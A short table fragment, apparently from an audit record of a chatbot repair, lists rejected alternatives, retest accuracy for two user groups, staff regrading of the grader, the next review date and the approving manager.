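| Alternatives | 48 combinations tested; one with a smaller gap rejected because overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points, against a limit of 0.5 |
| Retest | 5,000 new chats from each group: 90.2 and 89.9 percent correct; gap of 0.3 points, with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1.3 |
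| Grader check | Staff regraded 1,000 of the retest chats from each group; error rates attached |
| Next check | At the next change of model, instructions or search method, and within three months in any case |
| Responsible | Name of the manager who approved the repair, and the date |
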